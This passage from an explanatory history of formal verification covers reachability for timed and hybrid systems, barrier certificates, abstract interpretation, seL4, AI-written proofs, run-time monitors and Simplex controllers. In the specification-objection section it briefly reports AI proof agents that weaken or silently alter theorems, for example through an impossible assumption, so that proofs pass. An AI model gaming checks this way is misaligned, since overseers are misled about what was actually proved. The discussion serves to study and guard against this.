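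The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks. For ten clocks, each compared with numbers up to 10, Alur and Dill's formula gives an upper limit of about 10²³ regions. Reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete, like model checking for systems described by formulas. Alur and Dill point out that it would still be PSPACE-complete if time advanced in whole ticks, so the difficulty doesn't come from the real numbers.

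The method also works if the bounds are fractions, since an engineer can turn them all into whole numbers by choosing a smaller unit of time. No unit does this for both 1 and √2. *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) proves that reachability becomes undecidable when the coefficients in the conditions can be either of these two numbers, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every such automaton.

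### Hybrid automata

A *hybrid automaton* has a finite number of modes, each with its own law for how continuous variables, such as position, temperature and water level, change over time. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a tank whose water level rises at 1 to 3 cm per second or falls at 2 to 4, depending on the position of a valve.

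An algorithm can decide reachability for automata of this type under two conditions. The automaton must never compare two variables that follow different rates, and it must set a variable to a new value whenever that variable's rate changes. An automaton with *n* variables that meets both conditions translates into a timed automaton with 2*n* + 1 clocks. The second condition is severe for physical machines because a change in rate usually leaves the value where it was. Turning the valve, for example, changes how fast the water rises but does not reset its level.

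Without that condition, reachability is undecidable even for a timed automaton with one added *stopwatch*, a clock that the automaton can pause. Henzinger and colleagues proved this by making such an automaton simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can run any program. A real number has unlimited digits, so one variable can store a counter of any size, for example by representing *n* as 1/2ⁿ. The automaton reaches a certain state exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

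Any sound method will therefore fail on some systems, either by running forever or by giving no verdict, though it may still be possible to verify a particular tank or vehicle. Most methods for continuous machines sometimes give no verdict because they compute an over-approximation, usually for a limited time.

### Set propagation

The most common method follows a whole set of states through time, much as a simulation follows one state. It is simplest for a *linear* system, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus a disturbance. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

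1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, and enlarge it to cover everything that can happen during the first time step.
2. Move the shape forward by one step, by multiplying it by a matrix that represents the dynamics.
3. Enlarge the result by the most that disturbances and approximation errors can add in one step.
4. If the shape contains no unsafe state, return to stage 2, until the time limit.

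Suppose a cart is between 0 and 1 m past a marker and moves at 1 to 1.2 m per second. A tenth of a second later, it is 0.1 to 1.12 m past the marker. If bumps in the floor can shift it by a centimetre either way, the program records 0.09 to 1.13 m. The method is sound because this interval includes every possible position, but the interval has grown.

The choice of shape matters a great deal. A box is cheap to store but cannot tilt. A *zonotope* has a centre *c* and a list of vectors *g*₁, …, *g*ₚ called generators, and consists of all points

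*c* + α₁*g*₁ + … + αₚ*g*ₚ, with every α between −1 and 1.

The generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce a square, and adding (1, 1) turns it into a hexagon. To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, a program multiplies the centre and each generator. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. Both operations take little computation even in high dimensions. A box in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, but as a zonotope it needs only 100 generators.

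Upright boxes can grow much larger than the sets they enclose, a problem called the *wrapping effect*. For example, a system might start from an upright square with sides of length 2 and rotate it around the origin by 45° per step. After one step the true set is the same square standing on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of 2.83. The program then rotates this larger box and encloses it again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has sides of 32 and 256 times the area. Smaller steps make the growth worse. At 1° per step, a full turn stretches each side about 480-fold, compared with 16-fold at 45°.

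A zonotope can rotate with the system, so it does not need a new enclosure at every step. But each step adds generators for the disturbances, and the next step must multiply all the generators accumulated so far. The total work therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. Replacing a long list of generators with a shorter one that encloses the same set saves work but brings back the wrapping effect.

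Linear systems avoid this problem because the effects of the starting state and of each disturbance add up, so the program can track them separately. At each step it multiplies only the starting set and the latest disturbance set, then adds the disturbance set to a running total that it never multiplies again. The work then grows in proportion to the number of steps, with no loss of accuracy.

### Linear systems with 125,000 variables

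Developers of these tools compare them every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. The largest linear problem is a heated block, divided into a grid of points whose temperatures are the variables. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) records that the tool CORA bounded the temperature at the centre for 125,000 points in about 20 minutes. Neither of the two participating tools has a result for a million points, where the matrix of the dynamics would take up eight terabytes if stored in full.

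This problem is easier than its number of variables suggests. The heated part of the block starts at a single unknown temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, so only one number is uncertain, and the specification concerns only one point. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite an analysis of linear systems with more than a billion variables. That analysis also relied on simple starting and unsafe sets, and on each variable affecting few others.

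The randomly generated problems are a better test because the tools' developers don't see them in advance and the generator places unsafe states close to the reachable set. CORA solved one with 5,000 variables and five disturbances in 27 seconds, but the other tool, JuliaReach, solved none with 500 or more variables. These systems are strongly damped, so the effect of any disturbance soon dies away.

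CORA also completed a proof for unlimited time, for a platoon of three vehicles that may lose radio contact. It enlarged the reachable set at one moment by 1% and checked that the system later re-entered this larger set. From then on, the system can only repeat behaviour that the analysis has already covered. This is the same idea as the fixed point in symbolic model checking.

### Nonlinear systems with 15

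Most machines are not linear. A car's sideways speed, for example, depends on its forward speed multiplied by the sine of its heading. In a nonlinear system, the combined effect of several causes is not generally the sum of their separate effects, and a matrix can only approximate the motion.

A common remedy is to approximate the dynamics by a linear system near the current set and add a bound on the error. For example, if a variable *x* grows at the rate *x*², the linear approximation near *x* = 1 is 2*x* − 1, which is wrong by (*x* − 1)². The error is at most 0.01 when *x* is within 0.1 of 1, but it can reach 0.25 when *x* is within 0.5. A wide set therefore needs a large error bound, which makes the next set wider, and the enclosure can quickly become useless. Splitting the set into smaller pieces helps, but halving it along every dimension produces 128 pieces for seven variables and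 32,768 for fifteen.

The nonlinear category of the 2026 competition shows how much the width of the starting set matters. One of its problems models enzyme reactions with seven variables over 20 units of time. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list these times in seconds:

| Starting range of each variable | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
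|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.01 | 24 | 9.3 | 12 | 1.1 |
| ± 0.05 | 99 | 17 | 29 | 0.7 |
| ± 0.1 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |

DynIbex had to split the widest starting set into 64 pieces, even though the organisers set a more lenient safety limit for that set. JuliaReach uses *Taylor models*, which track how the current state depends on the starting state by expressing it as a polynomial plus a small error interval. It was also by far the fastest on a pair of coupled oscillators with five variables. CORA took almost ten minutes on the oscillators, after its developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and added artificial boundaries by hand to stop the computed set from growing uncontrollably.

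The largest nonlinear problem was a power grid recovering from a fault. It had 15 variables governed by differential equations, and further equations linking them to the rest of the grid. Only CORA solved it, in about five minutes. The tools also differ in what they prove. For a car following a planned path, CORA let the disturbances vary over time, while JuliaReach, which was almost five times as fast, could only treat them as unknown constants.

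Even when a tool finishes, its result may be inconclusive. Chen and Sankaranarayanan proved that with one version of an automated insulin pump, a patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. They could not prove this for another version. The glucose might exceed the limit, or the over-approximation might be too coarse to rule that out.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Set propagation needs a finished controller to analyse. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead finds the states from which *some* controller could keep the machine safe, whatever the disturbance. John Lygeros, Claire Tomlin and Shankar Sastry proposed this approach for hybrid systems. It treats control as a game in which the disturbance is chosen to force the machine into unsafe states and the controller must keep it out of them.

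Suppose a cart is heading for a wall at 2 m per second. Its brakes can slow it by 2 m per second every second, so on a level floor it needs 1 m to stop. If a slope can cancel up to half of the braking, it may need 2 m. At this speed, a cart 1.5 m from the wall has not hit anything yet, but in the worst case no controller can stop it before it hits the wall.

To find all such states, a program lays a grid over the state space. It gives each grid point *x* a number *l*(*x*), the distance to the nearest unsafe state, which is negative if *x* itself is unsafe. Starting with *V* = *l*, it then repeatedly updates every point by the rule

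*V*(*x*) ← min( *l*(*x*), max over controls of min over disturbances of *V*(*x*′) ),

where *x*′ is the state a short time later. *V*(*x*) becomes the smallest distance to danger that the controller can guarantee. When the values stop changing, the controller can stay safe from every state where *V* is positive, by choosing the control that achieves the maximum. As the time step shrinks, the rule turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

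This method works for nonlinear dynamics and gives an answer for all starting states at once. But it is approximate, because *x*′ usually falls between grid points and the program has to estimate the value there from neighbouring points. A strict proof would also need a bound on the error in these estimates.

The main obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 points per dimension and 4 bytes per point, the storage grows like this:

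| Dimensions | Grid points | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

Describing a slow cart takes three dimensions, for its position and heading, while describing a drone takes twelve, for its position, orientation, velocity and rates of rotation. Adding dimensions causes the same state explosion as adding components.

*Decomposition* avoids the large grid by breaking the system into parts. In a simple car model, heading and speed depend only on the driver's commands, and position depends on heading and speed. If the commands stay constant during a time step, a program can work out the ranges for heading and speed first, then treat each position coordinate separately. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that decomposition methods can handle loosely coupled systems with hundreds of variables. If a system with twelve variables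 split neatly into four groups of three, the four grids would take 16 megabytes.

The groups often influence each other, though. A program can allow for this by treating whatever one group receives from another as a disturbance within known limits. The analysis remains sound, but it also accounts for combinations that can't occur, so it may classify states as unsafe even though the machine could have stayed safe from them.

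A neural network can replace the grid. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. In DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, training penalises the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Other researchers train the network on simulated experience, which requires no explicit model of the dynamics but usually a great deal of simulation. In both versions, storage depends on the size of the network rather than on a power of 100.

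Using a trained network gives up the guarantee, because training can only sample the state space. A network that is accurate on average may still give a positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Its output is an estimate of the safe set until someone verifies it separately.

### Barrier certificates

One can also prove safety without computing the reachable set, by finding a *barrier certificate*. This is a function *B* of the state that is negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never changes from negative to positive along any trajectory. It is the continuous counterpart of the sets that IC3 looks for in a circuit.

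A weight on a damped spring has position *x* and velocity *v*. Its position changes at the rate *v*, and its velocity at the rate −*x* − *v*. The weight starts with *x*² + *v*² at most 1, and any position beyond 3 is unsafe. The function *B* = *x*² + *v*² − 4 is at most −3 at the start and more than 5 in every unsafe state. Its rate of change is 2*xv* + 2*v*(−*x* − *v*) = −2*v*², which is never positive, so *B* stays at or below −3 and the weight never reaches an unsafe state.

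Checking this took one line of algebra, but the method doesn't provide a way to find *B*. A common approach is to assume that *B* is a polynomial and use an optimisation program to search for its coefficients. To ensure that an expression is never negative, the program tries to write it as a sum of squares. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients with two variables and 1,820 with twelve. At degree 6, a polynomial in twelve variables has 18,564. If the search fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may need a more complicated barrier. Althoff and colleagues explain that success depends on how far the reachable states are from the unsafe ones and how complex the reachable set's shape is.

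The 2026 competition included a tool of this kind, PRoTECT. For the enzyme reactions, it found barriers in 4.4 seconds regardless of the width of the starting set. These barriers prove safety for unlimited time, whereas the four set-propagation tools covered 20 time units. For the coupled oscillators, it took 338 seconds, and because of numerical instability the barrier satisfied its conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. It solved none of the other five problems. The car model contains a cosine, which the tool cannot express as a polynomial, and several problems involve switching between modes or require something other than safety.

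When someone finds the right function, the proof can be very short. In one problem, three substances react, and the task is to find a tight bound on the sum of their concentrations. Set propagation took between 25 seconds and almost two hours, depending on the tool and the reaction rates. The theorem prover KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds. It added the three equations together, and all the terms cancelled, which proved that the sum never changes, for any reaction rates. Geretti and colleagues note that this involves no approximation, though it also gives no information about the individual concentrations.

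Some researchers now train a neural network to serve as the barrier. Manganaris and colleagues warn that such a function may violate the conditions in parts of the state space that training did not sample. A solver can search for these violations and add any it finds to the training examples, in a loop similar to counterexample-guided refinement. If the solver proves that none exist, the barrier provides the same guarantee as one derived by hand.

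## The 2000s: covering all runs of a program without listing them

Set propagation encloses every position a cart might reach in a single shape. Patrick and Radhia Cousot described much the same idea for computer programs in 1977. In *abstract interpretation*, an analyser runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values, so one analysis covers all runs. Programs need something like this because they have so many possible states. A computer with only one megabyte of memory has about 8 million bits, and therefore about 2 to the power of 8 million states, whereas the circuit checkers of the 1990s handled hundreds or thousands of yes-or-no variables.

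### Abstract values

An *abstract value*, such as "negative" or the interval [0, 3], describes a set of ordinary, or *concrete*, values. *Concretisation*, written γ, turns an abstract value into the set it describes, so for whole numbers γ([0, 3]) is {0, 1, 2, 3}. *Abstraction*, written α, turns a set into the tightest available abstract value that covers it, so α({0, 3}) is [0, 3]. Abstracting a set and then concretising the result may add values, here 1 and 2, but never loses any.

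The analyser also needs an abstract version *f*♯ of every operation *f* in the program. Adding [0, 3] and [10, 20], for instance, gives [10, 23]. The analysis is sound if each abstract operation covers everything the real one can produce:

*f*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*f*♯(*a*)) for every abstract value *a*.

Keeping one interval per variable takes little computation, but it loses any relation between variables. Suppose *x* is between 0 and 1, and the program sets *y* = *x* and then *z* = *x* − *y*. *z* is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1]. *Octagons* also record limits on the sum and difference of each pair of variables, which is enough to get *z* = 0. Polyhedra can record any linear inequality, but they take much more computation. Researchers later used intervals and their refinements to bound the outputs of neural networks.

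### A loop from 0 to 1000

Loops are the hard part, because the analyser doesn't know in advance how often the program will go round. Take this one:

```
i = 0
while i < 1000:
    i = i + 1
```

Let *X* be the interval for *i* whenever the program tests the condition. The program has either just started, with *i* = 0, or just been through the loop body. So *X* has to satisfy

*X* = [0, 0] ⊔ ((*X* ∩ (−∞, 999]) + 1),

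where ⊔ gives the smallest interval that contains both sides. A solution is a fixed point, as in symbolic model checking. Starting from [0, 0] and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives [0, 1], then [0, 2], and after 1,000 rounds [0, 1000], which no longer changes. This works, but it takes as many rounds as the program itself. For a loop with no upper limit it would never end.

*Widening* speeds this up by guessing. If a bound is still moving, the analyser pushes it to infinity, and *narrowing* then tries to pull it back:

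1. The first round turns [0, 0] into [0, 1]. The upper bound has moved, so widening makes the interval [0, ∞).
2. The second round starts from [0, ∞). The test cuts this to [0, 999], the body turns it into [1, 1000], and adding the start gives [0, 1000]. That lies inside [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) already covers every run.
3. Narrowing replaces the infinite bound with the one just computed. Another round reproduces [0, 1000], and the analyser stops.

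When the loop ends, *i* is at least 1000 and lies in [0, 1000], so it is exactly 1000. Inside the loop, *i* is at most 999 before the addition, so at that point it can safely index an array of 1,000 elements numbered from 0. The analysis would take the same number of rounds for a loop to a billion. Widening always ends here because each bound can jump to infinity only once.

Narrowing cannot always correct the guess. If the programmer writes the condition as "*i* is not 1000", the program behaves identically, but an interval cannot leave out a number in its middle. Removing 1000 from [0, ∞) therefore leaves [0, ∞), so narrowing changes nothing and the analyser warns of an array error that can't happen. A simple fix is to widen in stages, first to numbers that appear in the program and only then to infinity. The analyser then tries [0, 1000] first, which is a fixed point.

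### Rice's theorem

No such fix removes every false alarm. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A similar limit applies to run-time errors. If a program contains no division and we add a division by zero after its last line, the new program divides by zero exactly when the old one finishes. An analyser that was always right about division by zero could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

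As with hybrid automata, a sound automatic method must therefore sometimes raise a false alarm or fail to answer. Many commercial bug finders are instead unsound by design and will miss some errors. The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an exact answer can be computed in principle, but there are far too many states to search.

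The theorem only rules out an analyser that is perfect on *all* programs, which nobody needs. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, only needs an analyser that works on its own software.

### Astrée and the Airbus software

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after a number in its guidance software proved too large for the 16 bits allotted to it. The accident prompted the first large-scale automatic analysis of programs by abstract interpretation. A few years later, the Cousots and their colleagues in Paris began building Astrée, an analyser for flight-control software written in C.

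In November 2003 Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines. The analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC, used 300 megabytes of memory and raised no alarms. Because the analysis is sound, the absence of alarms proves that the program has no run-time errors under the stated assumptions. The team then extended Astrée to the A380's software, in time for the aircraft's first flight in 2005.

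Their first analyser raised about 1,200 alarms on software of this kind, and an engineer would have had to examine each one by hand. Further work reduced the number to 11 and then to zero.

This was possible because the programs are so alike. Each is essentially one large loop that reads the sensors, computes and sends commands, many times a second. It uses no recursion and allocates no more memory while it runs. Engineers generate most of the code from block diagrams, so the same few patterns occur thousands of times, and extending the analyser to handle one pattern removes many alarms at once.

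Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, are a good example. A filter's next output depends on its last two, and this pair of numbers tends to spiral inwards. With intervals, the wrapping effect enlarges the box around the pair until widening sends it to infinity and the analyser reports an overflow. The team therefore added ellipses as a new abstract value. The filter moves every point in a suitable ellipse to a point in the same ellipse, so the bound holds however long the filter runs.

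The specification was just as narrow. It ruled out only run-time errors, meaning division by zero, out-of-bounds array access and arithmetic overflow, so a program that moved the rudder the wrong way could still pass. This specification isn't specific to the A340, so nobody had to write one for it, and checking it depends mostly on the ranges of variables, which abstract values describe well. The proof also relies on ranges that engineers supply for the sensor inputs, and on a maximum flight time, without which a counter that goes up every cycle would eventually overflow. Such assumptions can fail, as on Ariane 5, which reused guidance code from Ariane 4 and overflowed on a number that had always been small enough on the earlier rocket.

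### Deductive proof and seL4

To prove that a program computes the right result, someone usually has to supply an idea that the analyser can't find. Suppose a program starts with *i* = 0 and *s* = 0, and as long as *i* < *n* it adds 1 to *i* and then adds *i* to *s*. It should end with the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*. The idea is an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program tests the loop condition. Here it is *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 together with *i* ≤ *n*, and the proof has three parts:

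- At the start both numbers are 0, and the invariant holds.
- If it holds before a round, it holds afterwards, because *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, and *i* was below *n*.
- When the loop stops, *i* is equal to *n*, so *s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

The loop stops because *n* − *i* falls by 1 each round and can't become negative. These few lines cover every *n*, and so infinitely many runs. The reasoning is the same as in IC3 and barrier certificates, but the data can be any size, and no algorithm finds a suitable invariant for every program. People therefore wrote the invariants and most of the proof themselves in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks each step.

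The classic example of how much work this takes is seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls how other programs use memory and hardware. In 2009 its developers finished proving that its C code, about 8,700 lines, does exactly what its specification prescribes for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day for each line of code. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

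CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Because such proofs took so much work, hardly anyone attempted a full proof of ordinary software.

### Proofs written by language models

A proof assistant checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. If a language model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Only a small part of the checker has to be correct for this to work.

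The effort required has since fallen very quickly. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes how AI agents, overseen mainly by one person, produced more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for textbook algorithms in a few weeks. The agents wrote that code new, along with its proofs, but by October 2026 language models were also writing proofs for existing software.

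Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project collects small programs that test whether a library crashes when given random data. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications requiring that the library not crash on any data.

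EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote in a few weeks for the proof assistant Rocq. They show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as long as the seL4 proof. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof. No human could read all this, but nobody needs to if the proof checker works and the theorem is the right one.

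Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the targets that Claude could not prove. Other proofs failed at first because the theorem was false. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to patch a bug it found, the proof applies only to the patched version.

Astrée needed both a narrow family of programs and a narrow specification. These libraries come from many authors, who did not write them to suit an analyser, so the restriction on programs has largely gone. The main specification is still nearly the same as Astrée's, so a library that meets it never crashes but may return the wrong answer.

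Deeper specifications are possible too, though someone has to write them. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proving security properties of the unmodified machine code of the Signal messaging app's library. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long.

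### The specification objection

A proof assistant confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the real program or that the theorem is what anyone wanted. This old objection matters more now that proofs take less work to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that when a language model writes the model of the program, the specification and the proof, errors in the first two can go unnoticed if nobody reviews them.

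One example of a wrong model involves Etcd, a database that keeps its copies consistent with a protocol called Raft. As part of a benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd's version of Raft. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check even though it had little to do with Etcd. In the same benchmark, descriptions by leading language models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

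Wrong theorems can be harder to spot. A researcher gave one system the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system formalized the claim but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. An agent whose reward depends on finishing the proof has a reason to weaken the theorem in this way. Having another language model review the theorem helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Rust programs in which such reviewers missed a quarter of the failures.

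One answer is to verify the compiled program. Then no language model has to paraphrase the source code, and the compiler no longer matters. The proof still relies on a description of the processor and operating system, which many proofs can share. But that description can also differ too much from the systems people use. Anthropic's proofs cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, with all library code built in. Anthropic points out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the standard C library, usually glibc, separately. The proofs also leave out hardware faults.

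Part of this gap closed within days. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc built in. This was much harder than on RISC-V. The string comparison function has 14 instructions in the RISC-V library that Anthropic used, but 316, with 45 jumps, in the glibc version for the processor in this proof. The theorem assumes that specific processor, an operating system that never refuses memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is still starting up. These conditions are reasonable for a first result, but an attacker might well try to break one of them.

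Another answer is to take the specification from something that already exists, as Anthropic did with the tests. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads a program in Rocq and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean, another proof assistant, must satisfy. This approach works well for rewriting working code, but it also preserves any mistakes in the old code.

Specifications can also be tested. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The proof could not show that the description itself was right, so the team compared the interpreter with the standard one on 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. Like any testing, this can miss errors.

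For Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues had one agent write the specification with a person's guidance, then had other agents search for the proof. The system accepts a proof only if it proves the approved specification, so the agents can't make their task easier by changing the theorem. This still leaves about 26,000 lines to take on trust, three times the length of seL4's C code. Part of that describes the processor, and later proofs can reuse it. The rest is about Signal, and someone who understands the protocol has to read it.

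## The 2000s: monitors and fallback controllers at run time

A proof about a program covers every possible run, including many that will never happen. A *run-time monitor* checks a single run as it happens and reports any violation of a specification. Because it doesn't have to work out what else the program could do, it can check programs that are far too large to verify. But a run without a violation doesn't prove that the next one will be free of them, and a report may come too late to prevent harm.

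### From a rule to a table

Suppose a downloaded program may read files and may send messages, but must not send anything after it has read a file. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, uses this rule as an example. A monitor for it needs only three states:

| Current state | File read | Message sent | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | Something read | Nothing read | Nothing read |
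| Something read | Something read | Violation | Something read |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

For each event, the monitor looks up one cell of the table and stores the new state. The table stays the same size even if the program and its environment have too many states to list, because it records only what the rule requires about the past.

Engineers can also generate such a table from a temporal-logic formula. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which goes roughly like this:

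1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy it. One event may lead to several possible next states.
2. Find the states from which the automaton can still accept some continuation.
3. Convert the automaton into a table in which each event leads to exactly one next state.
4. Do the same for the negation of the formula, and run both tables side by side.

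The verdict is "false" if the first table shows that no continuation can satisfy the formula, and "true" if the second shows that no continuation can violate it. Building the tables takes time that grows exponentially with the formula's size, but they are built only once, before the program starts. In the paper's experiments, processing each event then took about 0.001 milliseconds, which allows about a million events per second.

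Collecting the events can take much more computation than looking them up. If a rule depends on the program's entire state, the monitor has to interrupt the program after every machine instruction. A rule about files takes much less computation to check, because the operating system already takes control whenever a program opens a file.

### True, false or not yet known

A monitor evaluates a run using only the part that has happened so far. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses a definition in which the verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the specification, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Because "true" and "false" verdicts cover every continuation, they cannot change as the run proceeds.

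Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot with three requirements, which a monitor can settle to different degrees:

- **Never enter the conference room while it is busy.** The verdict becomes "false" if the robot does so. It can't become "true" while the robot might still break the rule later.
- **Visit the break room at least once.** The verdict becomes "true" when the robot arrives. It can't become "false", because the robot may still go there.
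- **Keep returning to both offices forever.** The verdict is always "inconclusive", because any finite record could continue either way.

A monitor of this kind cannot determine whether the last requirement holds, however long it runs. Nor can it determine whether everyone who presses the button at the pedestrian crossing eventually gets a green light. Adding a one-minute deadline makes the crossing rule a safety property, and a monitor can then report anyone who has waited more than a minute.

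Missing observations cause further uncertainty. If a camera covers only the corridor, a monitor may not have enough information to determine which room the robot entered. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases. One of them means that the answer is unknown, but that this monitor will never detect a violation.

### What a monitor can enforce

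A monitor that receives each step before the program carries it out can stop the program just before a violation, rather than only report it. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. It bases each decision on the steps so far, so it has to stop every bad run after finitely many steps. It also can't allow a temporary violation that the program might later correct, because the program might end first.

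Stopping a program can't make it do anything useful. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else until it delivers the service, but the program can still keep the payment and halt without delivering it.

Observing a single run is not enough to check secrecy, because whether a program's output reveals a password depends on what it would have printed if the password had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program reads the password file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

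Such a monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. One example is "No user waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the limit were ten program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if an unpreventable event can never break it.

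Monitors that can suppress and insert actions, known as *edit automata*, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose a bank's program must never leave a transfer half finished. Once it withdraws money from one account, the record violates the rule until it deposits the money in the other. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to forbid the withdrawal, but an edit automaton can hold the withdrawal back until the program issues the deposit, and then carry out both. This works only if the program can continue without seeing the effect of the withdrawal, and it still doesn't help with limits in seconds.

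All of this assumes that the program can't tamper with the monitor and that the monitor receives every relevant event. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some deep in the system. If the definition of "message sent" leaves one out, the program can use it to break the rule without the monitor reacting.

### The Simplex architecture

Like the clock, a moving machine cannot be paused between two steps. The cart from the section on continuous machines approaches a wall at 2 m per second and may need 2 m to stop if the floor slopes. A monitor that checks whether the cart has hit the wall will detect the collision too late to prevent it. To keep the cart safe, something has to brake while the cart still has room to stop.

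Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general way to do this in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The *Simplex architecture* combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). A common alternative is to build several different versions of a component and hope that they don't all fail together. In slides with the same title as Sha's paper, Foo summarises its argument against relying on this: splitting a budget between versions can make a system less reliable, and a simple, reliable core matters more.

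Sorting a list is an easy example. A fast sorting routine may be hard to verify, while a slow one is simple. If the fast routine can only swap items, it can't lose any, and one pass over its result shows whether they are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast routine takes too long, the slow one does the job. A cart needs more care, since there is no second attempt after a collision. A Simplex design for it has four parts:

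- The *main controller* steers the cart in normal operation. It may be a neural network or any other program that nobody has verified.
- The *fallback controller* is a simple trusted controller. Here it only applies the brakes.
- The *recoverable region* is a set of states from which the fallback controller provably keeps the cart safe.
- The *switching rule* hands control to the fallback controller before the cart can leave this region.

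At speed *v*, the cart may need *v*²/2 metres to stop, so the recoverable region contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. Suppose the switching rule runs ten times a second, and the main controller can increase the speed by at most 1 m per second each second. By the next check, a cart moving at 2 m per second could have travelled 0.205 m and reached 2.1 m per second. It would then need another 2.205 m to stop. The rule must therefore apply the brakes unless the wall is at least 2.41 m away.

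This can be proved by induction. The cart starts in the recoverable region. At each check, either no action by the main controller can take the cart out of the region before the next check, or the fallback controller takes over and keeps the cart safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its actions, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

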